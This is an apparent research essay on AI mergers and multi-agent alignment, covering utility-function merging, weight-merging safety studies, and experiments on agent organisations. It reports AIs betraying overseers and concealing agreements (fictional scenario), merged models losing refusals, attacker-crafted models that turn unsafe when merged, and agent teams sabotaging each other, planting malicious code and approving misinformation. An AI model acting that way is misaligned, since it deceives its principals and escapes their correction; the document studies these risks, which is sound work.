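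The rule would also make the merger work in the safe example. The new AI could try both combinations and give the contents to whichever parent had guessed correctly, so each parent would expect 2.7.

Smaller disagreements can matter just as much to a system that observes a great deal. Suppose Alice believes that some event happens 60% of the time, Bob believes 50%, and neither ever changes their mind. If it happens 600 times in 1,000, Alice's weight grows to more than 500 million times Bob's. Bob can limit his losses by initially giving Alice's theory a 10% probability. He then assigns every possible series of observations at least a tenth of the probability that she does, so her weight can never exceed ten times his.

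A merged superintelligence might therefore serve both parents equally in its first year and almost ignore one of them by its tenth. This shift would follow from what the parents had agreed, but it would look like value drift, an unintended change in a system's goals. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to know what each parent believed at the time of the merger and what the merged system had observed since.

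The rule gives more weight to the goals of whichever parent AI predicts better, regardless of what those goals are. If the parent that cared about people made worse predictions, people would lose influence even if nothing was wrong with that parent's values or with the merged system. Critch suggests that a person with mixed values of this kind might feel the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. A merged AI might report it the same way, and its designers could mistake the result of a bet between the parents' predictions for moral progress.

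The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two superintelligences that shared all their evidence might agree about most things, so their weights would hardly change. But they might not share it freely. Critch notes that Alice could offer Bob some of her weight in exchange for information.

### How much a weight of 0.3 secures

Suppose an aligned AI, here one that pursues human welfare as its designers intend, merges with an AI that has an unrelated goal. The aligned AI gets a weight of 0.3 in the combined utility function. Suppose also that all resources form one divisible quantity, and let *s* be the share that the merged AI spends on human welfare.

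If both parents have logarithmic utility, the merged AI maximises 0.3 ln *s* + 0.7 ln(1 − *s*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.3/*s* = 0.7/(1 − *s*), so *s* = 0.3 and people get 30%. If both parents have linear utility, the goal with the larger weight gets everything, so people get nothing. Other combinations give other results for the same weight:

| Aligned parent's utility | Other parent's utility | Share spent on human welfare |
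|---|---|---|
| ln *s* | 1 − *s* | about 43% |
| ln *s* | ln(1 − *s*) | 30% |
| √*s* | √(1 − *s*) | about 16% |
| *s* | ln(1 − *s*) | 0 |
| *s* | 1 − *s* | 0 |

An aligned parent with linear utility would foresee this and refuse a fixed weight of 0.3. It might accept a random draw with a 30% chance of getting everything, since it would value that as highly as a guaranteed 30% share, but most people would not. To avoid such gambles, designers would have to build an AI that valued the first resources it got much more than later ones.

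Real resources also differ, and the parents may want different ones. If both have linear utility, the merged AI gives each resource to whichever goal gains more from it after weighting. The aligned parent then gets anything it values more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as highly as the other parent does. The Earth might be such a resource. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, care little about the Earth and are willing to leave it to an aligned AI, Elara-3.

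### Who sets the weights?

In Critch and Russell's paper, the merging parties are people, companies or states that want to build one AI together, so they choose the weights themselves. Critch and Russell hope that better methods of sharing will persuade rival nations to own a powerful AI jointly. Otherwise, they might race to build separate systems and leave too little time to make them safe. In Dai's proposal, the AIs choose the weights, so their designers can influence the result only indirectly, through the goals, beliefs and resources they gave their AIs.

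Pareto-optimality is little help in choosing a policy because, as Critch points out, serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal too. The other player would reject that policy because neither will accept less than its fallback, the outcome it expects if the talks fail.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should pick the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose that in a war an aligned AI would expect to end up with 20% of all resources and its rival with 60%, while the fighting destroyed the rest. If both have linear utility, Nash's solution gives each its expected share from war plus half of the resources that fighting would destroy, so they get 30% and 70%. Suppose the rival then develops a weapon that would cut the aligned AI's share after a war to 10% without raising its own. The split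 becomes 25% and 75%. AIs that expect to merge may therefore have a reason to arm themselves first.

Caring about people can also weaken an AI's bargaining position. In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out war, but they demand more than their strength justifies. They know Elara-3 dreads the deaths a war would cause and would accept a smaller share rather than risk one. Together, Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space.

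This is fiction, but cautious bargainers fare much the same under Nash's solution. If both sides get nothing without a deal and both have linear utility, they split the resources evenly. If one side's utility is instead the square root of its share, that side gets only a third. Diminishing returns protect people once the parents have fixed the weights, but they can reduce what an aligned AI gets in the bargaining.

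The parties may also lie. Critch warns that Alice could exaggerate how good her fallback is to get a higher weight, or misreport her beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to her. Agents that cannot check each other's claims may do better with a procedure that gives nobody a reason to lie, such as letting one party cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

### People whom no party represents

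A weighted average of utility functions contains only the goals of the merging AIs. If none of them cares about a group of people, the merged AI gives that group's welfare zero weight.

A country's AI may not represent the country's interests when it bargains with other AIs. In the scenario, China's leading AI, Deep-2, bargains for half of space for its own purposes, and China's government learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it.

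People might do better if the AIs remained separate. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) study a user who deals with several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. They find that competition between the AIs can benefit her if some weighted average of their utility functions comes close to hers (that is, if hers lies approximately within their "convex hull"). This condition is easier to meet as more diverse models become available.

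Suppose one AI maximises *H* + *D* and another maximises *H* − *D*, where *H* is the user's welfare and *D* is the amount of advertising she sees, which doesn't matter to her in itself. If they merged with equal weights, the resulting AI would maximise *H*, her welfare alone. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it would maximise *H* + 0.6*D* and would sacrifice some of her welfare for more advertising. The user has no say in the weights, and after a merger she can no longer play the AIs against each other, as she could while they competed.

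### Shared law and corrigibility

Dai returned to the subject in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country in which to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson argued that humans could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. Dai replied that AIs that merged their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace, so trying to preserve human institutions for that purpose would probably be futile.

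That may be too pessimistic about law in general. In the scenario, Consensus-1, a jointly built AI, enforces the division of space as a legal system would. But it enforces only what the parties agreed to, so it doesn't protect anyone left out of the division. Humans keep a quarter of space because one of the parties bargained for them.

Dai also argued that corrigible AIs seemingly could not merge with others. Suppose one AI's designers can shut down or change both it and any successor it builds, while nobody controls the other AI. If the designers kept this power over the merged system, they could delete the other AI's goal after the merger, so the other AI would refuse to merge. If they lost this power, the corrigible AI would have handed its assets to a system they could not correct. Dai worried that corrigible AIs would then fall behind rivals that were free to pool their resources, which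 would put pressure on designers to give up corrigibility.

But designers may welcome the obstacle, because it stops their AI from leaving their control by merging. The obstacle is also smaller when both AIs are corrigible. Their designers could agree that the merged system would accept changes that both teams approved, though each team could then block a correction that the other thought urgent. A corrigible AI that didn't merge could still trade with other AIs. How far it would fall behind AIs that merge depends on how much better merging is than trading, which nobody has measured.

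### Could AIs really merge this way?

Nobody has shown two AI systems merging by combining their utility functions, so the case for such mergers is theoretical. One objection is that current models have no written utility function to combine. Developers can already average the weights of two networks, but that is not the same as averaging their goals.

A defender of Dai's proposal could answer that the AIs do not need a written formula. They might find the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and average the outputs, or train a successor to make the compromises they had negotiated. If merging brought large advantages, AIs whose goals were easy to isolate would gain the most. That would be bad for humans, because a goal such as making paperclips is much easier to isolate than human values.

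Verification is a harder problem for the proposal. Dai's argument that parents can easily check a new AI applies if they write its goal in code. If they trained it instead, they could watch every step and still not know what goal it had acquired. The AIs in the scenario have this problem, and are only fairly sure that they have built their agreement into Consensus-1. If an AI would hesitate to build even its own successor, as Gatlen expects, it should be even more careful about one it designs with a rival.

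But the AIs might merge without being certain that the merger would work. In the example of the war that destroys 20% of all resources, suppose that a failed merger would leave both parents with nothing. With a suitable split, both would still prefer merging to fighting as long as the merger had more than an 80% chance of success. They could knowingly accept a nearly one-in-five risk that the new system would have a goal neither they nor their designers had chosen.

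Coordination might also be harder for AIs than for humans. Humans have bodies, so those who break agreements are easier to find and punish, whereas a program that can copy itself elsewhere may be able to cheat and disappear. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents a more general dispute about whether groups of agents act like a single agent. One speaker argues that groups usually avoid any series of trades that guarantees a loss, but often pass up guaranteed gains. The other expects sufficiently competent participants to take those gains.

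Suppose two AIs can each veto any project. One project would raise the first AI's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and another would do the reverse. If the AIs consider the projects one at a time, they veto both. A merged AI that weighted the two utility functions equally would carry out both projects, raising utility by 2 under each original function. But the AIs could get the same result without merging if they voted on the two projects as a package, as human negotiators often do. Ordinary deals might therefore give AIs much of the benefit of a merger.

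AIs might also get better at coordinating only gradually. If they made their agreements openly, designers would then see the agreements become more binding before any full merger, and would have time to restrict them. In the scenario, Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries about the arms-control treaty, but not about the division of space.

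## What happens to values when networks or minds are joined

Two AIs without written utility functions could not merge by adding them together, but they might merge by combining the networks or minds that hold their values. Developers already combine trained networks, and researchers have measured how this affects safety training. Nobody has joined two human minds, but Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered how it might happen and what would happen to the people's values.

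### How developers merge networks

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) treats the change that fine-tuning makes to these numbers as a "task vector", which developers can add to other models. To merge two models that started from the same base, a developer adds a weighted sum of their task vectors to it:

*θ*(merged) = *θ*(base) + *λ*₁[*θ*₁ − *θ*(base)] + *λ*₂[*θ*₂ − *θ*(base)]

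Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the parameters of the two parents, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much of each parent's change goes into the merged model. Merging produces a single network without further training. Public websites now host tens of thousands of models made this way, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Task vectors can also be subtracted, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting the task vector of safety training can turn a safe model back into an unaligned one.

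The parent networks need the same architecture, and usually a common base model. A network does the same thing whatever order its neurons are in, so two networks trained separately may do the same job with their neurons in different places. Averaging them would then blend unrelated neurons. *Model Merging* (2026) describes methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. These can work well, but they don't work if the networks have different numbers of layers or neurons.

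A weighted sum of parameters, unlike a weighted sum of utility functions, can produce a disposition that neither parent had, because a network multiplies many of its parameters together. Suppose only two parameters matter in an agent that maintains a company's computers. One, *x*, measures how persistently the agent looks for a way around obstacles to its task, and the other, *y*, measures how good it is at getting past security controls. Its tendency to break through a control without permission is *x* × *y*.

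The base model has *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. One parent has learned persistence (*x* = 1, *y* = 0). It keeps trying but cannot get past a control. The other parent has learned security testing (*x* = 0, *y* = 1). It can get past controls when asked, but it gives up when a control blocks its own task. Both parents have a tendency of 0 to break through controls without permission. If the developer adds both task vectors in full, the merged model has *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and its tendency is 1. Adding half of each still gives a tendency of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

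Real networks have billions of parameters, and no single one represents persistence, but the effect still occurs in them. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an attacker can prepare models that each pass safety checks but become unsafe once somebody merges them.

### Does safety training survive a merger?

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones could make the result unsafe. To address this, they generated examples of safe behaviour and adjusted the merge until the model did well on them, treating safety as another skill to combine.

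More recent results are more complicated. Ma and colleagues made 120 merged models from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). They merged each of the three with either a version trained on mathematics or an "uncensored" version, whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They varied the merging method and the weight, gave every model the same 400 harmful requests, and counted an answer as a failure only if two automated judges both called it harmful.

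Before merging, Qwen failed on 20% of the requests, Llama on 17% and Mistral on 48%. Adding the uncensored version raised the rate to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama. Adding the mathematics version seemed to make both models safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of that improvement to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. With Mistral, both versions raised the failure rate to between 51% and 65%, and the mathematics version did nearly as much damage as the uncensored one. Safety after merging depended mainly on the parent models and on how firmly the base model had learned to refuse, while the choice among four merging methods hardly mattered.

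One kind of safety training can also interfere with another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 3, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. One copy learned to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harm, and got 77% right. The other learned to refuse requests disguised to get past its safeguards, and refused 88% of them. When they merged the two with equal weights, the merged model still refused 81% to 85% of the disguised requests, depending on the method, but it graded at most 12.9% of the medical requests correctly, which is worse than guessing.

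The likely reason is that equal weights did not give the parents equal influence. Learning to refuse had changed the parameters four to five times as much as learning to grade, perhaps because the refusing copy saw about 29 times as many examples. To test this, the researchers trained a new refusing copy on as many examples as the grading copy. Three of the four methods still lost the grading ability. The fourth got 20% of the grades right and refused only 29% of the disguised requests, about as many as the untrained base model did, so it kept little of what either parent had learned.

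Two AIs that added their utility functions would need a common scale. Merging parameters raises the same problem in a worse form, because the size of the changes to a parent's parameters is only a rough guide to how much of its behaviour the merged model will keep. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the changes to equal size but have not tried it. They studied only one pair of skills in a very small model, so larger models may behave differently.

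Merging can weaken bad dispositions as well as good ones. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examined the broad misalignment that can follow from narrow harmful training, as it did in the insecure-code experiment. Merging methods designed to stop the parents' changes from interfering with each other caused the largest reductions in both the behaviour targeted in training and the broader misalignment, with a slightly greater effect on the misalignment. But merging can also weaken a model's restraint without removing its dangerous knowledge. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when researchers merged instruction-trained Gemma and Qwen models with their base models, the results scored worse on a test of toxic language, while their scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed.

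### What alignment-aware merging recovers

Developers can also use merging to repair safety. Fine-tuning a model for a new job often weakens its refusals, even if the training data are harmless. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging the fine-tuned model with its earlier version restores much of the lost safety without any new safety data. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a more selective method that merges in a safety-trained model only at some layers. After this merging, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on mathematics scored 78.5% on a mathematics test, higher than before, and was less harmful than the original model.

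Ma and colleagues' repair starts by comparing a base model with a copy that has lost its refusals. The difference shows which direction of change in the parameters removes them. Before merging in another parent, the developer deletes the part of that parent's change that points in this direction. The table gives the failure rates on the 400 harmful requests when the parent was the uncensored version:

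| Base model | Before merging | Ordinary merge | Merge with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 20% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 17% | 31% | 18% |
| Mistral | 48% | 59% | 48% |

The models' mathematics scores changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but the repair works only on the kind of damage used to define the direction. When a parent model had instead lost its refusals through further training, the merged Qwen model failed 47% of the time without the repair and 45% with it.

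*AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) builds alignment into the merging process. It looks for parameters close to those of all the parent models, but penalizes changes more heavily in directions that affect alignment. In the paper's simplified example, the penalty for a change in a sensitive direction is nine times the penalty for a change of the same size in an insensitive one. The method adds a further penalty if a measure of alignment falls below a chosen minimum. The paper reports better alignment across five families of models with no loss of usefulness. But the penalties discourage a loss of alignment without ruling it out, and they protect only what the measure captures, which is how clearly the network's internal states separate safe requests from unsafe ones.

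Measurement is a weak point of most of this research. Ma and colleagues found that a model's record on a fixed list of harmful requests did not predict how well it would withstand someone who kept adapting the requests. Models that looked equally safe on the list differed widely under attack, often because of a weakness the base model already had. Most of these experiments also test whether a model refuses requests or recognizes harm. A model can refuse every harmful request and still have almost any final goal, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

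### How human minds might be joined

Sotala and Valpola begin with the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connect the two halves of a brain. Severing them leaves two minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Linking two people's brains with a comparable number of connections might do the reverse and produce one mind that knows what both people knew. Technology was nowhere near this in 2012, when an implant that let a patient control a robotic hand had 96 electrodes.

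Sotala and Valpola think an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain, would work better. It would learn to work with the rest of the brain, probably over months or years. Two people could link their exocortices and share memories while each kept a separate stream of attention. A third route starts from emulations, which are human minds copied into software. If two emulations, Albert and Bob, ran on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might be no different from connecting two of Albert's own. They admit that they leave out many practical details, and the exocortex depends on the unproven assumption that most of the cortex runs variations of one basic algorithm.

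Shared memory would be the main attraction of merging minds. An economist joined to a physicist could notice a link between the two subjects that neither would have known to ask about. The paper leaves open whether people could share memories without also sharing values. If they could, minds that wanted to keep their own goals could still get much of the benefit of merging.

The paper describes several ways values could go wrong in people who did merge fully. Their values might conflict, or might agree only at a coarse level. Two communists might merge, study communism further, and discover that one favours Lenin's version and the other Mao's, or one might stop believing in communism altogether. Even if their core values did match, the combination could produce new preferences that nobody could have anticipated, as happened with the two-parameter agent. Sotala and Valpola suggest that longer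 and deeper integration might reduce the conflict, though they note that individual people already have plenty of contradictory preferences.

The merged person, Albob, would remember being both Albert and Bob. On some philosophical views of identity he would be both of them, and on others he would be a new person and Albert and Bob would no longer exist. This leaves practical questions unclear, such as whether Albob would have to keep Albert's promises. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks how connected minds would upset our individualistic ideas of what we owe each other.

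Sotala and Valpola also see merging as a kind of alliance. A mind that wants to protect Finland's economy could merge with one that wants to protect Sweden's, and the new mind would pursue both aims. They argue correctly that neither original mind could then betray the deal, but their example of the communists shows that the deal can fail without a betrayal. If the merged mind came to care only about Sweden, no separate mind would be left to object on Finland's behalf.

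### Would a merger of AIs go the same way?

Present experiments most closely resemble a merger between copies of one model that a company had fine-tuned for different jobs. Their parameters would be compatible, and the company could carry out the merger itself. Leading AIs from rival companies would probably have different architectures, so they could not average their parameters. They would have to train a successor instead, and the merging experiments provide little evidence about what that successor would learn.

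People who merge models today can also try many weights and methods, test every result, discard the failures and keep the original models. Humans might have none of these chances if AIs negotiated a merger. The AIs themselves could still test the merger on copies first. Sotala and Valpola, drawing on work by Carl Shulman, make this point about emulations, which could experiment on copies of themselves until something worked if they were willing to have those copies deleted. But the AIs would be checking that the result served their own goals, and would look for harm to people only if at least one of them cared about it.

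Merging could expose an AI to sabotage. Sotala and Valpola imagined someone building a flawed mind to join an enemy's merged mind and damage it, and the attack on merged networks is a small-scale version of this. Two AIs that distrusted each other might therefore refuse to combine their existing networks and prefer to build a new system together, as Dai proposed.

If designers had a say in the merger, they would need to know what to protect. Ma and colleagues could restore refusals because they depended on something close to a single direction in the parameters. The team could find that direction by comparing two versions of the same model. Nobody has shown that concern for human welfare depends on a similarly simple structure.

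## Whether aligned agents make an aligned group

Designers might hope to avoid the problems of merging by keeping their AIs separate and aligning each one. This would work if a group of aligned AIs were also aligned as a group. A developer who tests a model only by itself, then lets customers run it in teams, assumes this.

The simplest form of the claim is that if a model follows a written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution, when it does a job alone, several copies that share the job should follow it too.

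### Why a group might be safer than its members

One reason to expect aligned agents to make an aligned group is that members can review each other's work. Suppose an agent is about to break its specification, and three others each have a 70% chance of noticing. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Majority voting should also reduce errors. If three agents each judge correctly 90% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 97.2% of the time.

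Copies of one model do not fit these calculations well because they tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. If three copies of a reviewer all overlook the same 30% of violations, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed.

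Teams do not reliably improve performance either. A Google DeepMind preprint from late 2025, covered in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, suggests that a team of agents often does worse than one agent working alone.

A group may not act on a problem even when one of its members notices it. Suppose each of five agents would refuse a harmful job half the time, independently of the others. If any agent can veto the job, the group refuses it about 97% of the time. If the group goes ahead with whoever is willing, it refuses only when all five agents do, which happens about 3% of the time.

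### The same model alone and in an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim directly in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the team work at Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents that all ran the same model. The agents in an organisation had different roles, sent each other messages and worked towards a common goal. In every task, unethical choices could improve the business results.

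Ten of the tasks were consultancy jobs, such as making a bank's loans more profitable or helping a company cut staff. Each resembled a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company or person. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other, and one playing a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine the discussion before writing its own proposal. This makes it less likely that role-playing explains the results.

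Seven AI models from different developers graded every proposal on a scale of 1 to 7, once for business value and once for adherence to Anthropic's constitution. Shen and colleagues call the second grade an ethics score, but claim only that it shows whether a model behaves as its developer specified.

The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided up the work and coding agents approved each other's changes. One task was to build a news recommender from data in which misinformation tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers could count the false articles and the missed cases, so these tasks needed no graders.

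With Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. In the consultancy, the single agent's ethics advantage was 2.92 points on the 7-point scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals earn nearly full marks for ethics. Without refusals, the advantage was 2.27 points. On a brief about the growth of a social media company, for example, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53 for ethics, and organisations averaged 3.41.

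The AI graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if the client carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one crowdworker rated each proposal, so agreement between raters is unknown. Still, the AI graders' possible preference for cautious language is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

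The organisations' business advantage in the consultancy is harder to interpret, because the business rubric penalises a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. An agent that declined to help a bank exploit poor borrowers and suggested something better would therefore score badly for business almost by definition.

### How a team loses a constraint

The transcripts suggest two main explanations. The first is that constraints get lost when a manager divides up the work, because each agent gets a narrow subtask and tends to drop any constraint not written into it. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents who made financial projections or searched the web did not consider them. A single agent given the whole problem always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

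One pair of attempts at the news recommender shows what this can do. The single agent ranked articles by the formula

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

A dubious article with an engagement of 100 and a risk of 0.9 would score 37, and a reliable one with an engagement of 50 and a risk of 0.1 would score 46.5, so the reliable article would come first. In the team, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which used the formula

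0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest scores at the top. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The task had set a limit of 5%, so the single agent failed too, though by much less.

Shen and colleagues say neither agent in the team could see the other's work, but they also describe a codebase that all the coding agents shared. Perhaps the agents could have looked at each other's work and did not.

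The second explanation is that agents who object fail to change the result. In the loan task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance their loans or pay late fees. The single agent refused to target them and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business.

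The organisation advised the bank to look for customers in zip codes where households earned less than $45,000, and to sell them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, it responded by recommending documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. Its proposal scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

Elsewhere in the consultancy, agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them. This is close to the rule that a group goes ahead with whoever is willing.

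The software agents deferred to each other instead. In one attempt at the news recommender, the agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and then approved the work. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that another agent is responsible for alignment.

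Agreement after a discussion can also mislead. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents debated medical questions. Debate left fewer detectable contradictions between the agents, but their reasoning became less similar. In one example, three agents correctly chose the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat, but gave three incompatible accounts of how it works. A designer would be wrong to take their agreement as a sign that they had checked each other's reasoning.

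### Does a better model make a better team?

The gap might simply mean that Opus 4.1 was not aligned well enough, so Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Most of the gap disappeared in two of the three settings.

A new model could narrow the gap by fixing what goes wrong in organisations. It could also make every agent more cautious, which would raise the scores of single agents and organisations alike and leave the gap as it was. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted the equation

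score = baseline + *β*₁*M* + *β*₂*N* + *β*₃*MN*

where *M* is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and *N* is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap with the old model is *β*₁, and *β*₂ is the new model's effect on a single agent. The last number, *β*₃, is the interaction term, the extra effect of the new model on an organisation. The gap with the new model is therefore *β*₁ + *β*₃. If better members fully fixed the group, *β*₃ would cancel *β*₁. If they only made everyone more cautious by the same amount, *β*₃ would be zero.

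The results for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 (*β*₁) | Effect on single agents (*β*₂) | Extra effect on organisations (*β*₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy, the new model raised a single agent's score by 0.066 and an organisation's by 0.504, which nearly closed the gap between them. In the news task, it raised both by 0.213, so the gap stayed the same.

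This is good evidence that better members can make a much better group. It is weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 fixed anything specific to teamwork, because no score can exceed 1. In the sepsis task, single agents scored close to 1 with Opus 4.5, only 0.024 higher than with Opus 4.1, so only the organisations had much room to improve. A model that was merely more cautious everywhere could therefore have closed the gap between single agents and organisations. In the news task, single agents had more room to improve, and the gap remained.

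The organisations also lost most of their business advantage where the ethics gap closed. That advantage fell from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. The experiment therefore does not show that a team can keep its members' standards and still get much better results than one agent. The averages also obscure a few proposals with very low ethics scores, which organisations wrote for an election campaign and a Detroit car plant even with Opus 4.5.

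The researchers again found large gaps with another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4, but no general gap with two OpenAI models, so the gap is not universal among AI teams. But the OpenAI results are only weak evidence for composition. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics both alone and in an organisation, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and their organisations worked badly. OpenAI did not train its models on Anthropic's constitution, so the researchers also graded them with criteria from OpenAI's Model Spec. On those criteria, the single agent did better in only some scenarios, by 1.4 points for the bank loans and 0.3 for a company valuation.

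Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies and flat teams, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. In the loan-approval experiment, by contrast, changing the order of four agents greatly changed their decisions. The members' instructions mattered more in the consultancies, which had higher ethics scores when fewer of their agents had been told to ignore ethics. A designer who wants an aligned group should therefore still start with aligned members.

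### When the members answer to different people

All the agents in an organisation served the same client. Agents that work for different people can each be aligned with their own user and still together produce a result that none of the users would defend.

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue this case in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, without an experiment. They imagine that agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company have to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company cares about costs.

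Suppose two governments each have 50 doses of a medicine, and 80 people in the first country and 20 in the second will die without one. If each government's agent serves its own citizens, the first country treats 50 of its 80 urgent cases. The second treats all 20 of its own and gives the remaining 30 doses to people who are less ill. Thirty people die although there were enough doses for everyone in danger, and neither agent has disobeyed its government.

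Carichon and colleagues distinguish alignment with the task, with the preferences of each agent's user, and with human values in general. They argue that designers have to consider all three together, because agents can agree on the task, or find a compromise between their users, and still act against human values. They accept that there may be no solution that satisfies everyone.

Anthropic's researchers created a conflict between agents by telling three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. In tests of several models, the copies soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Each copy was trying to carry out its instructions, but its user would almost certainly not have wanted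 sabotage.

Newer models often did better. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although agents in some of those runs had first locked the others out. In several runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the group reached peace because the losers stopped following their own users' instructions. Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning individual agents.

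In *Deliberation and Drift*, Hung and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation in which four GPT-4o agents decided which casualties to treat first after a disaster. One agent was assigned a utilitarian outlook, one a duty-based outlook, one a libertarian outlook and one a reward-seeking outlook. The agents followed these outlooks at first, but their values drifted over five rounds of discussion. The reward-seeking agent adopted a cooperative tone while still giving answers that served its reward. The simulation is only weak evidence against the claim that aligned agents make an aligned group, because the researchers gave the agents conflicting values from the start and made one of them self-interested.

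*Alignment Backfire* (2026) comes closer to testing whether aligned agents make an aligned group, because it varied how many members of a group were aligned. It covers 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. Raising the share of aligned agents reduced what the study calls collective pathology in eight languages, including English, and increased it in the other eight, including Japanese. But the study aligned its agents through instructions placed before the conversation, so the results may not apply to models that learned their standards in training.

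Mixing agents can also help. In one negotiation experiment, neither of two agents proposed an ethically adequate way to share resources, but their final agreement could meet standards of fairness that neither would have reached alone. Whether aligned agents make an aligned group therefore depends on how they interact, as Großmann also argues. He adds that a group aligned as a whole could still cause harm when dealing with people, institutions and other groups, so designers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

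### A new goal or lost information?

The failures of Opus 4.1's organisations could have two different causes. The group might have lost information that its members needed to behave well, or it might have acquired a goal that its members did not have.

Groups of agents lose information. In a "hidden profile" task, a group has to choose between two options, and the decisive facts are scattered among its members. Suppose four agents are hiring, and all of them know three strengths of candidate A and one of candidate B. Each also knows one further strength of B that the others don't. Every agent sees three strengths against two and prefers A, but together they know five strengths of B.

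Anthropic ran 400 such tasks per model with groups of four. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The groups failed because agents either did not share their facts or did not press them against the apparent consensus, not because any agent had a bad goal.

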